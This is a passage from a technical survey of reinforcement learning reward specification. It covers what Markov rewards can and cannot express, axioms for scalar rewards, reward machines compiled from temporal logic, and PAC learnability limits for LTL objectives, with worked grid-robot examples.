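At least when a task is a ranking of policies, two environments can each have a Markov reward that expresses it without any single Markov reward working in both. Suppose there are two states and the agent can never leave the second. Write (i, j) for the policy that takes action i in the first state and j in the second, and let the task rank (2, 1) above (1, 1) and (1, 2) above (2, 2). In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent in the first state and action 2 moves it to the second. The policies (1, 1) and (1, 2) then never leave the first state and have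 equal returns, so (2, 1) must have a higher return than (2, 2), and action 1 must therefore earn a higher reward than action 2 in the second state. If the two actions swap their effects in the first state, the same reasoning shows that action 2 must earn the higher reward in the second state, so no Markov reward works in both environments.

### Safety and speed

Designers often start with several rewards, such as one for safety and one for speed, and a rule for combining them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a rule's ranking of all policies only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking.

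A common rule that fails this test is to maximise one thing subject to a floor on another. Suppose a robot should be as fast as possible provided that its safety score is at least 0.9. Policies below the floor are ranked by safety, and those above it by speed. Consider four policies:

| Policy | Safety | Speed | Ranking under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 10 | Below B, which is safer |
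| B | 0.85 | 0 | Above A |
| C | 0.95 | 10 | Above D, which is slower |
| D | 1.00 | 0 | Below C |

Going from A to B adds 0.05 to safety and subtracts 10 from speed, and so does going from C to D. The rule ranks B above A but D below C. A weighted sum changes by the same amount in both cases, so no choice of weights reproduces the ranking.

The exceptions are cases in which the rule involves no trade-off. If every policy meets the floor, only speed matters, and if no policy can get above it, only safety matters. The rule also reduces to one reward if both measurements rank the policies identically. Skalse and Abate show that, apart from similar exceptions, a single Markov reward can't express "safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker" either.

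Skalse and Abate also prove a related result about risk. Economists often describe a cautious person as someone who values each extra dollar less than the one before. The result is that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can represent this kind of caution about the return of another Markov reward over all conceivable trajectories. Whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that amount unless the state records it.

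### What the agent could have done

Some instructions concern options that the agent may never use. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a way back open, even if it never goes back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and define them with rewards that can depend on the environment's transition probabilities.

In any one known environment, an ordinary Markov reward is enough, because the designer can list the states with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward gives the right ranking in every environment, unless the task does not really depend on the transition probabilities. The proof is almost immediate from the definitions. The result matters mainly because it implies that someone has to work out the list again for every new environment, which an agent that learns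 by trial is supposed to make unnecessary.

LTL does not help with this because its formulas describe only what happens along a trajectory. Skalse and Abate point to computation tree logic, a relative of LTL that can also describe what could happen. They sketch, but did not test, a learning method in which the agent estimates how well it could return to the start and uses that estimate in its reward.

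Modal instructions could help agents avoid obstacles. A robot trained in a simulator might learn to drive along the edge of a staircase because the simulated wheels never slip. A modal instruction to avoid states from which it could quickly fall would make small errors in the simulator less likely to matter.

### What counts as expressing a task

For any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, it is easy to find a Markov reward that makes the policy optimal. Skalse and Abate give a construction that assigns a reward of 0 to the action the policy prescribes and −1 to every other action. They also show that a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when it consists of all policies that choose only from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state.

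The strongest reply to the impossibility results is that expressing a task may only mean making the right behaviour optimal. In that sense, a Markov reward can express any reach-avoid task with fixed obstacles and no deadline, because a policy with one fixed action per state is enough for these tasks. It can also express many tasks with a floor or a cap, since the best policy for them is sometimes of this kind.

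Skalse and Abate reject this definition because training in a complex environment rarely finds an optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. Another weakness of the construction is that the designer must already know the right action in every state.

However, ranking every pair of policies correctly is a strict requirement. Somebody who wants a robot to reach the kitchen without hitting anything has no reason to care how the reward ranks two policies that both drive into a wall. A reward that misranks such pairs may still train a good robot. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent loses if its designer replaces an inexpressible task with the closest Markov reward, which is what a designer would most want to know.

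Markov rewards cannot express some tasks even under the lenient definition. Every Markov reward in a finite environment with a fixed discount factor has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action per state. This rules out the route through the coffee machine to the office, and behaviour that has to be random, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare the problem to the difference between form and meaning in language. On their account, the reward is the form and a ranking of policies is the meaning, so two different rewards mean the same thing if they rank policies identically. They suggest that researchers state both before asking what a kind of reward can express. However, their informal version of the 2021 theorem is too strong, because they claim that every finite environment has a list of acceptable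 policies that no Markov reward can express. In an environment with a single state, a designer can make any set of actions optimal by giving those actions a reward of 1 and the rest 0.

### The axioms behind a single number

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, look for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over trajectories, without reference to any particular environment. They then build on four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s for choices under uncertainty:

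- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

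Each axiom excludes some goals. For instance, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals that cannot be compared with each other.

If preferences satisfy all four axioms, every trajectory has a utility u, and the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. The designer can then define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the utility of the trajectory so far. But this change may depend on everything that happened earlier, so the four axioms don't guarantee a Markov reward.

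For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, let A and B be two possible continuations, and write t·A for the step followed by A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. The step can shrink the difference between two continuations or remove it, but it cannot reverse the difference or create one. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward represents them, provided that the discount factor can vary from step to step.

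The task "take each action in exactly one state" violates the fifth axiom. Whichever of the two actions the agent took in the left state, the other is better in the right state. Changing the earlier action therefore reverses the preference between actions in the right state, and no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can produce that reversal.

Abel and colleagues also gave an example in which an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues excluded such tasks from the start, because the two policies produce the same trajectories. This seems reasonable, since a designer watching the agent couldn't tell which policy it was following.

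Later work has refined the axioms. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) restates the fifth axiom as a condition on the utility function. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) extends the approach to agents that randomise on purpose, by applying the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment.

### Obstacles under the axioms

The rule "reach the goal without hitting an obstacle" satisfies all five axioms. Let a trajectory have utility 1 if it follows the rule and 0 if it doesn't. After a hit, every continuation has utility 0, so the designer sets the discount factor for the step that hits the obstacle to 0. The step into the goal has a reward of 1 and also a discount factor of 0, because nothing later changes the utility. All other steps have a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1.

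The return multiplies each reward by all the earlier discount factors. If the discount factor drops to 0 at a hit, this product stays 0 from then on, so the score doesn't need the extra "already hit" bit. The learning algorithm treats the hit as the end of the run, even if the robot keeps driving. With a fixed discount factor, the score does need the bit. Whether this rule is non-Markovian therefore depends on the discount factor as well as on the chosen states.

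A Markov reward cannot express the task "visit the coffee machine, then the office". Before the agent has visited the machine, going to the office and doing nothing are both worth 0. Afterwards, going to the office is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. The visit creates a difference in value between the two options, so the fifth axiom fails and the reward needs memory. A reward machine can provide this memory, although *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) had to extend reward machines to handle tasks that involve counting.

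Adding memory to a reward function does not let it express a cap on the probability of a collision, because the cap violates independence. Suppose the cap is 10%. A detour never causes a collision and is worth 1, a shortcut causes one 20% of the time and is worth 3, and staying put is safe and worth 0. The detour is better than the shortcut because the shortcut breaks the cap. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot sets out or stays put. The plan is then worth 0.5 on average with the detour and 1.5 with the shortcut. The plan with the shortcut is now better, because it causes a collision exactly 10% of the time, which the cap allows. Expected utility can never produce this reversal, however much of the past the reward takes into account. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a more abstract example and show that caps can also violate continuity.

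### When nothing makes up for a collision

Some designers want to treat an unsafe outcome as infinitely bad. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines this as preferring any safe option to any option with a positive probability of the unsafe outcome. This preference violates continuity, which requires that some gamble between the best and worst of three options be exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose C is the unsafe outcome, and A and B are both safe, with A better than B. Any gamble between A and C is worse than B if C has a positive probability, and better than B if that probability is 0. No gamble is exactly as good as B, so no single number can represent these preferences.

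A pair of numbers can represent a preference that puts safety first. Building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, Shakerinava and colleagues show that the agent should first compare the probability of staying safe, and compare expected utility only if the probabilities are equal. In their example, an agent must get past an unsafe region to reach a target. The penalty method leads to a shorter path through the region, while ranking safety first leads to a path around it. Capping the risk at zero also leads to the path around it.

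They also prove that, with suitable discounting, an agent that ranks its objectives has a policy that takes one fixed action in each state and is optimal from every starting state. Under a cap, the best policy may have to randomize its actions and may depend on where the agent starts. They attribute this difference to the cap violating independence, which the ranking satisfies.

People rarely want a robot to give safety absolute priority. If every movement carries a tiny risk of collision, such a robot will never leave its dock. The designer can avoid this by putting the probability of reaching the goal without a collision first, and speed second. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives which allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice, and that an ordinary reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. For example, a large enough penalty for collisions is sufficient there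 if a perfectly safe policy exists.

### Objectives with different time horizons

Even a simple sum of two Markov rewards can require memory if their discount factors differ. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play pays 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work pays 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives these values:

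| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers every day, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the combined preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, must not change merely because time has passed, and must rank two options equally whenever every separate objective does. The combined discount factor must then equal that of each objective, which is impossible if the objectives have different discount factors.

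The solution is for the agent to remember each objective's current weight and multiply it at each step by that objective's discount factor. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing a second day before starting work is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while starting work immediately is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. With fixed discount factors, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed, so the agent needs to remember only the step count.

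The drawback is that the first day's preferences then govern every later day. Pitis considers this undesirable if people's preferences change, and suggests letting the old weights fade. A robot that must balance prompt deliveries against long-term wear from scraping along walls could face this problem even if no single scrape is forbidden.

Memory would remove some of these limits but not others:

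| Task | Source of the difficulty | Is memory in the reward enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal without a hit, with a fixed discount factor | Memory | Yes, one bit |
| Take each action in exactly one state | Memory | Yes, the previous action |
| Visit the coffee machine, then the office | Memory | Yes, one bit |
| Add up objectives with different discount factors | A trade-off that changes over time | Yes, one number per objective |
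| Be as fast as possible under a cap on collisions | A trade-off | No |
| Treat any risk of a collision as worse than any delay | A trade-off | No, but a large penalty can work in a known environment |
| Always be able to return to the start | The environment is unknown | No |

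## Turning a temporal formula into a reward with memory

One or two bits of memory would fix several of the tasks above, and a designer with a single rule can usually find those bits by hand. For longer lists of rules, Bacchus and colleagues wrote an algorithm that computes the memory needed from an MDP and the formulas, and later methods take the same approach.

### Working backwards from a formula

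In their scheme, the agent's reward at each step is the sum of the rewards attached to the past-looking formulas that are true at that point. Two of the formulas described earlier look like this, with the operators spelled out:

- goal ∧ ¬previously (once goal) is true only on the first arrival at the goal.
- goal ∧ previously (¬goal since request) is true only on the first arrival after a request.

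The algorithm uses an operation called regression. Given a formula and the current state, regression computes what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. "And", "or" and "not" carry over unchanged. The other cases are as follows.

| Formula | Condition on the previous step |
|---|---|
| goal | None if the agent is at the goal now; otherwise the formula is false whatever came before |
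| previously φ | φ |
| once φ | Either the condition for φ, or "once φ" |
| always so far φ | Both the condition for φ and "always so far φ" |
| φ since ψ | Either the condition for ψ, or both the condition for φ and "φ since ψ" |

The first-arrival formula is true exactly when the agent is at the goal and "once goal" was false one step earlier. So the agent has to keep track of whether "once goal" is true. Regressing "once goal" gives "true" at the goal and "once goal" everywhere else. This adds no new formula to track, so one bit of memory is enough.

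The algorithm then builds an expanded MDP in which each state pairs an original state with a label that records which of the relevant formulas are true. It starts from each possible start state with an empty past, follows every possible transition, computes the label on arrival and adds the pair if it is new. It stops when it finds no new pairs. On a 5 by 5 grid with one goal cell, the first-arrival formula produces at most 50 pairs. Each of the other 24 cells appears once for an agent that has already been at the goal and once for one that hasn't. The goal cell appears once for a first arrival and once for a later visit.

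Bacchus and colleagues also work through the formula "Q now, and P two steps ago". They assume that P and Q are the only propositions, which gives four original states, and that any state can follow any other. In the two states without Q, the agent only needs to know whether P held one step ago, because the next reward may depend on it. In the two states with Q, it also needs to know whether P held two steps ago, because the current reward depends on that. This gives 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 expanded states, whereas recording the last three states in full would take 64.

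Every trajectory in the original MDP has exactly one counterpart in the expanded one, with the same probabilities and rewards. The reward in the expanded MDP depends only on the current pair, so standard algorithms can find the best policy. To follow that policy, the agent only has to update its label after each observation.

If the formulas have total length L, each original state gets at most 2ᴸ labels. The simplest version of the algorithm tracks every part of every formula. It may distinguish pasts that make no difference to later rewards, so the designer may have to merge duplicates afterwards. A more careful version tracks only the formulas that regression produces, which guarantees the smallest possible expanded MDP, but finding those formulas can take an exponential number of rounds. Bacchus and colleagues suggest trying the careful version first and switching to the simple one for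 any formula that causes trouble.

### Working forwards with an automaton

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, build the memory from forward-looking formulas over finite trajectories. After each step, their construction replaces the formula with what the rest of the trajectory must satisfy. These remaining formulas become the memory states of an automaton.

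Consider the rule "visit q, then p, and never enter O", where O marks an obstacle. As a formula, this is F (q ∧ F p) ∧ G ¬O. Suppose that no cell has more than one of these labels and that the run ends as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. The automaton then has four memory states:

```
             q                   p
seeking q --------> seeking p --------> done
    |                   |
    | O                 | O
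    v                   v
  failed              failed
```

The next table lists every transition, along with what the rest of the trajectory has to satisfy in each memory state.

| Memory state | Remaining formula | On entering q | On entering p | On entering O | On entering an unlabelled cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking q | F (q ∧ F p) ∧ G ¬O | Seeking p | Seeking q | Failed | Seeking q |
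| Seeking p | F p ∧ G ¬O | Seeking p | Done, reward 1 | Failed | Seeking p |
| Done | G ¬O | Run over | Run over | Run over | Run over |
| Failed | False | Run over | Run over | Run over | Run over |

All other transitions have a reward of 0. The formula G ¬O remains after success because a later collision would still break the rule. If the robot had to keep driving, the automaton would need a transition from "done" to "failed", but the agent would already have received its reward by then.

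The past-looking version of this rule is p ∧ once q ∧ always so far ¬O. Regression shows that the agent must track two bits, one for "once q" and one for "always so far ¬O". After a collision it no longer matters whether the agent has visited q, so merging duplicate states leaves only "seeking q", "seeking p" and "failed". The two methods therefore produce the same memory.

Now put the agent on a 5 by 5 grid, starting at S:

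```
row 5    .  .  O  .  .
row 4    .  .  O  .  .
row 3    q  .  O  .  p
row 2    .  .  .  .  S
row 1    .  .  .  .  .
column   1  2  3  4  5
```

An enlarged state consists of a cell and a memory state. There are 25 × 4 = 100 such pairs, but the agent can reach only 46 of them. While seeking q or p, it can be in any of the 21 cells that are neither its current target nor one of the three obstacle cells, which gives 42 pairs across the two memory states. It can succeed only at p, which adds one pair, and it can fail only in an obstacle cell, which adds three.

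The start is directly below p, but going straight there earns nothing and leaves the agent seeking q. The shortest successful routes take 11 moves, five to reach q and six to get from q to p. They all pass through cell (3,2), in column 3 and row 2, once on the way to q and once on the way to p. With a discount factor of 0.9, each route's return is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

The next table gives the best return the agent can still get after each possible move from (3,2).

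| Memory state at (3,2) | Left | Right | Down | Up, into O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking q | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Seeking p | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0 |

So the agent should go left if it is seeking q and right if it is seeking p. Each enlarged state has a single value, so dynamic programming works again.

The agent receives the reward only once here because the run ends on success. Brafman and colleagues give a formula's reward at every step at which the trajectory so far satisfies the formula. If the run continued, the agent would receive 1 at every step after reaching p, for as long as it stayed out of O. With a discount factor of 0.9, those rewards could add up to 10, counted from the step on which it reached p. Brafman and colleagues suggest that designers who want to reward only the complete trajectory add a "stop" action and give the reward only after the agent has used it.

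With several formulas, the method builds one automaton for each, and the enlarged state contains the cell and the memory state of every automaton. Adding a rule adds one automaton and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

### Reward machines

An automaton of this kind only checks whether a trajectory satisfies a formula. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines, which also output the rewards. The paper's first example has the same four memory states as the grid above, with coffee in place of q, an office in place of p and fragile decorations in place of O.

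In the version that Toro Icarte and colleagues published two years later, a reward machine consists of:

- a finite set of memory states, including a start state
- a set of terminal states, possibly empty, which end the run
- a transition function, which gives the next memory state from the current one and the propositions that hold
- a reward function for each memory state, which can depend on the environment's state, the action and the next state

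A simple reward machine outputs a number that depends only on the memory state and the propositions, as in the grid example. The general version has a complete Markov reward function in each memory state, so a designer could penalize a robot for sharp turns only while it is carrying coffee. A machine with one memory state is an ordinary Markov reward function.

Reward machines can also reward partial progress. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, describe an office robot that must visit two offices in order and return to its starting point, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. Machines with loops can reward tasks that never end. For example, a machine can track a patrol through locations A, B, C and D in order, give a reward of 1 at D, and then reset so that every lap is rewarded.

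Designers can overlook that the machine, as defined, takes its input from moves, so it does not receive the label of the agent's starting cell at the outset. An agent that started at q in the grid would have to leave and come back before the machine registered the visit.

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues) explains how to compile formulas into a reward machine. The designer supplies a list of formulas with a reward for each, and software turns every formula into an automaton. Each memory state of the reward machine combines one state from each automaton. At each step, the machine adds up the rewards of the formulas whose automata are in an accepting state, meaning that the trajectory so far satisfies them. The same method works for regular expressions and other languages that can be turned into finite automata, so a designer can write different rules in different languages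 and combine them in one machine.

The compiled machine can give the reward more than once for the same success, for the reason given above. In their coffee example, Camacho and colleagues prevent this by adding a clause to the formula that says the agent, after collecting the coffee, may be in the office only at the last step of the trajectory.

The memory states also make it easier to add intermediate rewards. Camacho and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP in which the designer can choose any propositions at each step, and calculate the value of each memory state. They use the negative of this value as the potential in the shaping method of Ng and colleagues, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

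Shaping raises the return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves their ranking even when individual rewards look wrong. In the coffee example, with a discount factor of 0.9, that amount is 0.9. Breaking a decoration before collecting the coffee earns 0.9 immediately, while collecting the coffee earns nothing. An agent that waits forever earns 0.09 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting. Breaking a decoration is therefore still no better than doing nothing, and delivering the coffee is still better than either.

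### How fast the memory grows

The grid example needs only four memory states because there is always just one remaining formula to track. In general, there may be several ways left to satisfy a formula, each requiring some set of the formula's parts to come true. A formula with n parts can have up to 2ⁿ such sets. The automaton has to track which of these sets are still possible, so it can have up to 2^(2ⁿ) memory states.

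Some formulas cause this growth under any construction. For each n, there is an LTL formula of length proportional to n whose smallest automaton has at least 2^(2ⁿ) memory states, which is more than four billion for n = 5.

It is not hard to think of a rule like this. Suppose a robot passes signs that each show an n-bit code, and it succeeds if the code at the exit matches one it has already seen. If bᵢ means that the i-th bit is on, the formula is

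F (sign ∧ (b₁ ↔ F (exit ∧ b₁)) ∧ … ∧ (bₙ ↔ F (exit ∧ bₙ))),

where ↔ means "exactly when". The formula only has to compare n pairs of bits. But the robot doesn't know which code will be at the exit, so it has to remember which of the 2ⁿ codes it has seen. With five bits there are 32 codes, and 2³² possible sets of them.

Past-looking formulas have a better worst case. Camacho and colleagues give the same double exponential for them, but De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, point out that a single exponential is enough. Past-looking formulas still aren't the better choice for every rule. Both styles can express the same conditions on finite trajectories, but *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) notes that each can be much shorter than the other for some conditions. The rule about codes needs 2^(2ⁿ) memory states in either style, so any past-looking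 formula for it must be exponentially long.

Such extreme growth seems to be uncommon. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) tested a tool on 1,145 benchmark problems, each made up of 2 to 50 formulas, with a limit of five minutes per problem. Building the automata for the individual formulas took too long for only 30 problems. This is encouraging, although the problems come from a competition for software that generates programs from specifications, not from robotics. The result also doesn't show how large the automata become when combined.

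Combining the automata can produce a very large number of states even if each automaton is small. Ten rules with three memory states each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, or about 1.5 million enlarged states on a grid of 25 cells. The agent may never reach many of these. But Brafman and colleagues prove that if every automaton is as small as possible and every rule has its own reward, no two combinations are interchangeable, so the designer cannot save memory by merging them.

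Designers can save memory by giving several rules a single reward. Ten rules of the form "never enter this room", each with its own reward, need ten bits, or 1,024 possible memory states. If the designer only cares whether the agent obeys all ten, one bit is enough.

An agent with access to the reward machine also doesn't have to explore every enlarged state separately. After each move, it can calculate what would have happened in every memory state and update its estimates for all of them. Toro Icarte and colleagues built their learning algorithm on this idea.

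### Counts and return routes

A reward machine cannot keep an unlimited count, such as the number of parcels a robot has collected. A time limit removes the problem in principle, since a robot that can collect at most 100 parcels in a run needs only 101 count values. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) instead adds counters that the machine can increase, decrease and test for zero.

Another way is to add a stack, a list in which the machine can read and change only the top entry. In the main example in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), an agent has to find treasure in a maze and then return by exactly the same route. The machine puts each outward move on the stack. On the way back, it removes the top move whenever the agent makes the opposite one. A finite set of memory states can't do this if routes can be arbitrarily long.

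A stack can track everything that a single counter can, and more. Two or more counters are more powerful still, since they can simulate any computer program. But both stacks and counters can greatly enlarge the state. With four directions and up to ten outward moves, the stack can have about 1.4 million different contents, and simulating it with counters requires just as many combinations of values.

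In the maze, however, the agent can act well without seeing the whole stack. The top entry shows which move to undo next, so the agent only has to distinguish five cases: an empty stack and four possible top entries. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether the top few entries are enough in a given task, but the test requires first solving the problem with the full stack.

Adding a count or a route to the memory does not help with rules about infinite trajectories, such as "keep returning to p forever". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that ordinary reward machines cannot express these rules, which require a different kind of automaton.

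### Conditions on raw measurements

A robot's sensors measure positions, speeds and weights, but LTL formulas can refer only to yes-or-no propositions. Normally a programmer writes a labelling function to convert the measurements into propositions. Two approaches from 2026 let the designer refer to measurements directly in the specification.

*Do It for HER* does this with a first-order temporal logic, in which each proposition can be a formula about numbers, identifiers or other data. For a warehouse robot, the proposition "at the right parcel" might be

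(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ id = H123 ∧ weight < 10.

This means that the robot is within distance r of the point (x₀, y₀) and the parcel there has the right identifier and is light enough. Such formulas can also contain the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". A general-purpose solver checks them at each step, so the designer can set a new task by changing the formula, without writing new code to detect its conditions.

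The full logic is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine for every formula whether any trajectory satisfies it. One cause is that formulas can compare a variable with its value at the next step. *Do It for HER* removes this comparison and keeps temporal operators outside the conditions on data. Without this comparison, a designer can't directly write "the speed never rises by more than 1 in one step", although adding the previous speed to the state would restore this ability.

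The software compiles the remaining formulas in the usual way, by replacing each condition on the data with a letter and building an automaton for the resulting LTL formula. In one example, a car has to reach point A and then point B while its x-coordinate stays between two bounds. This becomes G a ∧ F (b ∧ F c), which has the same form as the q-then-p rule. If the run ends on success or failure, the same four memory states are enough.

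Krug and Neider keep the reward machine but put arithmetic conditions on its transitions. In a continuous version of the grid, the transition from "seeking q" to "seeking p" could require 0 ≤ x < 1 ∧ 2 ≤ y < 3. For each memory state and observation, the conditions must allow exactly one next memory state. They then prove that pairing the machine with the environment gives an ordinary MDP with a Markov reward.

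They use linear arithmetic for simplicity, so their conditions describe regions with straight edges. The distance condition in the warehouse example has squared terms, so it needs nonlinear arithmetic. They also discuss first-order reward machines, which Ardon and colleagues published in 2025. These can express conditions about whole sets of objects and often need fewer memory states, but they still require a labelling function.

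Both 2026 approaches make it easier to describe what is true at a single step, but neither adds any memory. A programmer who wrote the same conditions into a labelling function could get the same rewards from an ordinary reward machine. The practical advantage of including the conditions in the specification is that software can work with them. For example, the designer can leave the bounds of a region blank, and Krug and Neider's learning algorithm will look for values that fit the rewards the agent has received.

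An earlier proposal by Zhou and Li, also called "symbolic reward machines", is more expressive because its conditions and rewards can depend on the whole trajectory. Krug and Neider object that a designer who can write such rewards doesn't need the machine. Zhou and Li's machine could count parcels without limit, but its memory state might not contain everything relevant about the past, so pairing the machine with the environment would not guarantee a Markov reward.

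## What has been proved about learning from temporal formulas

A reward machine compiled from a formula can score each trajectory correctly, but the agent still has to find a good policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities at the start and estimates them from experience. Small errors in these estimates have little effect under discounted rewards, but under many temporal formulas even the smallest error can turn the best policy into the worst one. This limits what any learning algorithm can guarantee.

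### Two actions that look alike

Littman and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of an agent that starts in a good state and should stay in good states forever, written G good. It has two actions, each of which can keep it there or drop it into a bad state. Suppose the first action never drops it and the second does so one time in a million. An agent that always takes the first action is certain to satisfy the formula. An agent that always takes the second is still in the good state after n steps with probability 0.999999ⁿ, which falls towards 0 as n grows, so it is certain to violate the formula eventually.

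The agent can tell the actions apart only by seeing a slip. If it tries the second action 1,000 times, there is a 99.9% chance that it sees none, and its records for the two actions then look identical. After a million tries, the chance is still 37%. More tries would let the agent distinguish the actions at this slip probability, but for any number of tries the designer allows, there is some smaller slip probability at which the agent would probably see no slips.

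With a discounted reward, the agent could safely ignore such a rare slip. If each step in the good state gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the first action is worth 100 and the second about 99.99, so choosing the second lowers the expected return by only about 0.01. In general, the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is also nearly optimal in the real environment. Littman and colleagues point out that this is not true for LTL.

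### Which formulas come with a guarantee

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee means that, after a certain number of samples, the learned policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer chooses ε and δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which nobody knows in advance.

Yang, Littman and Carbin prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that an LTL formula has such a guarantee exactly when some fixed number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether a trajectory satisfies it. They call these formulas finitary. One example is a ∧ X a, which means "a holds now and at the next step".

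The core of the proof is a pair of environments for the formula F h, which means "eventually reach h". In the first, action 1 takes the agent to h with probability p, action 2 takes it to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second environment swaps the two actions. In each environment, repeating the right action eventually reaches h with probability 1. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be within ε of the best in both if ε is below one half.

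Until the agent has moved at least once, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. In at least one of the two, it will therefore choose a good policy at most half the time. The chance that N tries all leave it in place is (1 − p)ᴺ, so its probability of failure there is at least half of that. Keeping this below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 16 samples if p = 0.1, 161 if p = 0.01 and 1,609 if p = 0.001. The requirement grows roughly as 1/p, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every environment. This is true even if the agent can test any action in any state without first travelling there.

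To extend the result to other formulas, Yang and colleagues show that every formula outside the finitary class has a trajectory on which, at every step, the formula could still end up either satisfied or violated. For F h, this is a trajectory that never reaches h but always could. They use such a trajectory to label a similar pair of environments so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching h.

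Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for all "stay in good states" formulas. They add that their proof can be modified for "reach the goal" formulas. Yang and colleagues' result is stronger because it covers each non-finitary formula separately.

These theorems exclude most of the rules discussed so far, including ¬lava U goal, "visit q, then p" and "answer every request". They exclude even "answer every request within k steps", because the run has no time limit and the agent could miss a deadline at any later time.

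Both theorems are about the worst-case environment, so an agent in an ordinary one may still find the best policy quickly. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms work well in practice, and they suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. But the agent still lacks a stopping rule for training that is safe in every environment.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms need more samples when p is small. They paired each of five ways of turning formulas into rewards with each of three standard learning algorithms, and ran all 15 combinations on two tasks. One was F h, with p lowered from 0.1 to 0.001 in steps. The other was to reach a goal in a grid world with traps, where each attempted move left the agent in place with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. They trained each agent many times and recorded how often its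 policy came within 0.1 of the best.

On the first task, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. Yang and colleagues report similar results for the other algorithms and for the grid. They describe the growth in samples as exponential, but they divided p by about three at each step, so a requirement proportional to 1/p would also have roughly tripled each time. The lower bound they proved grows only in proportion to 1/p.

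### Why discounting changes the task

Many algorithms for temporal formulas convert the formula into a discounted reward and then use a standard learner. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example in which this approach selects the wrong policy. An agent must eventually reach a goal by either a fast route or a slow one. The fast route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The slow route leads to a waiting room, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability ε at each step. The slow route satisfies the formula with probability 1, compared with 0.5 for the fast route.

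Suppose every step at the goal pays 1. The two returns are then

fast: γ / (2(1 − γ))

slow: εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)).

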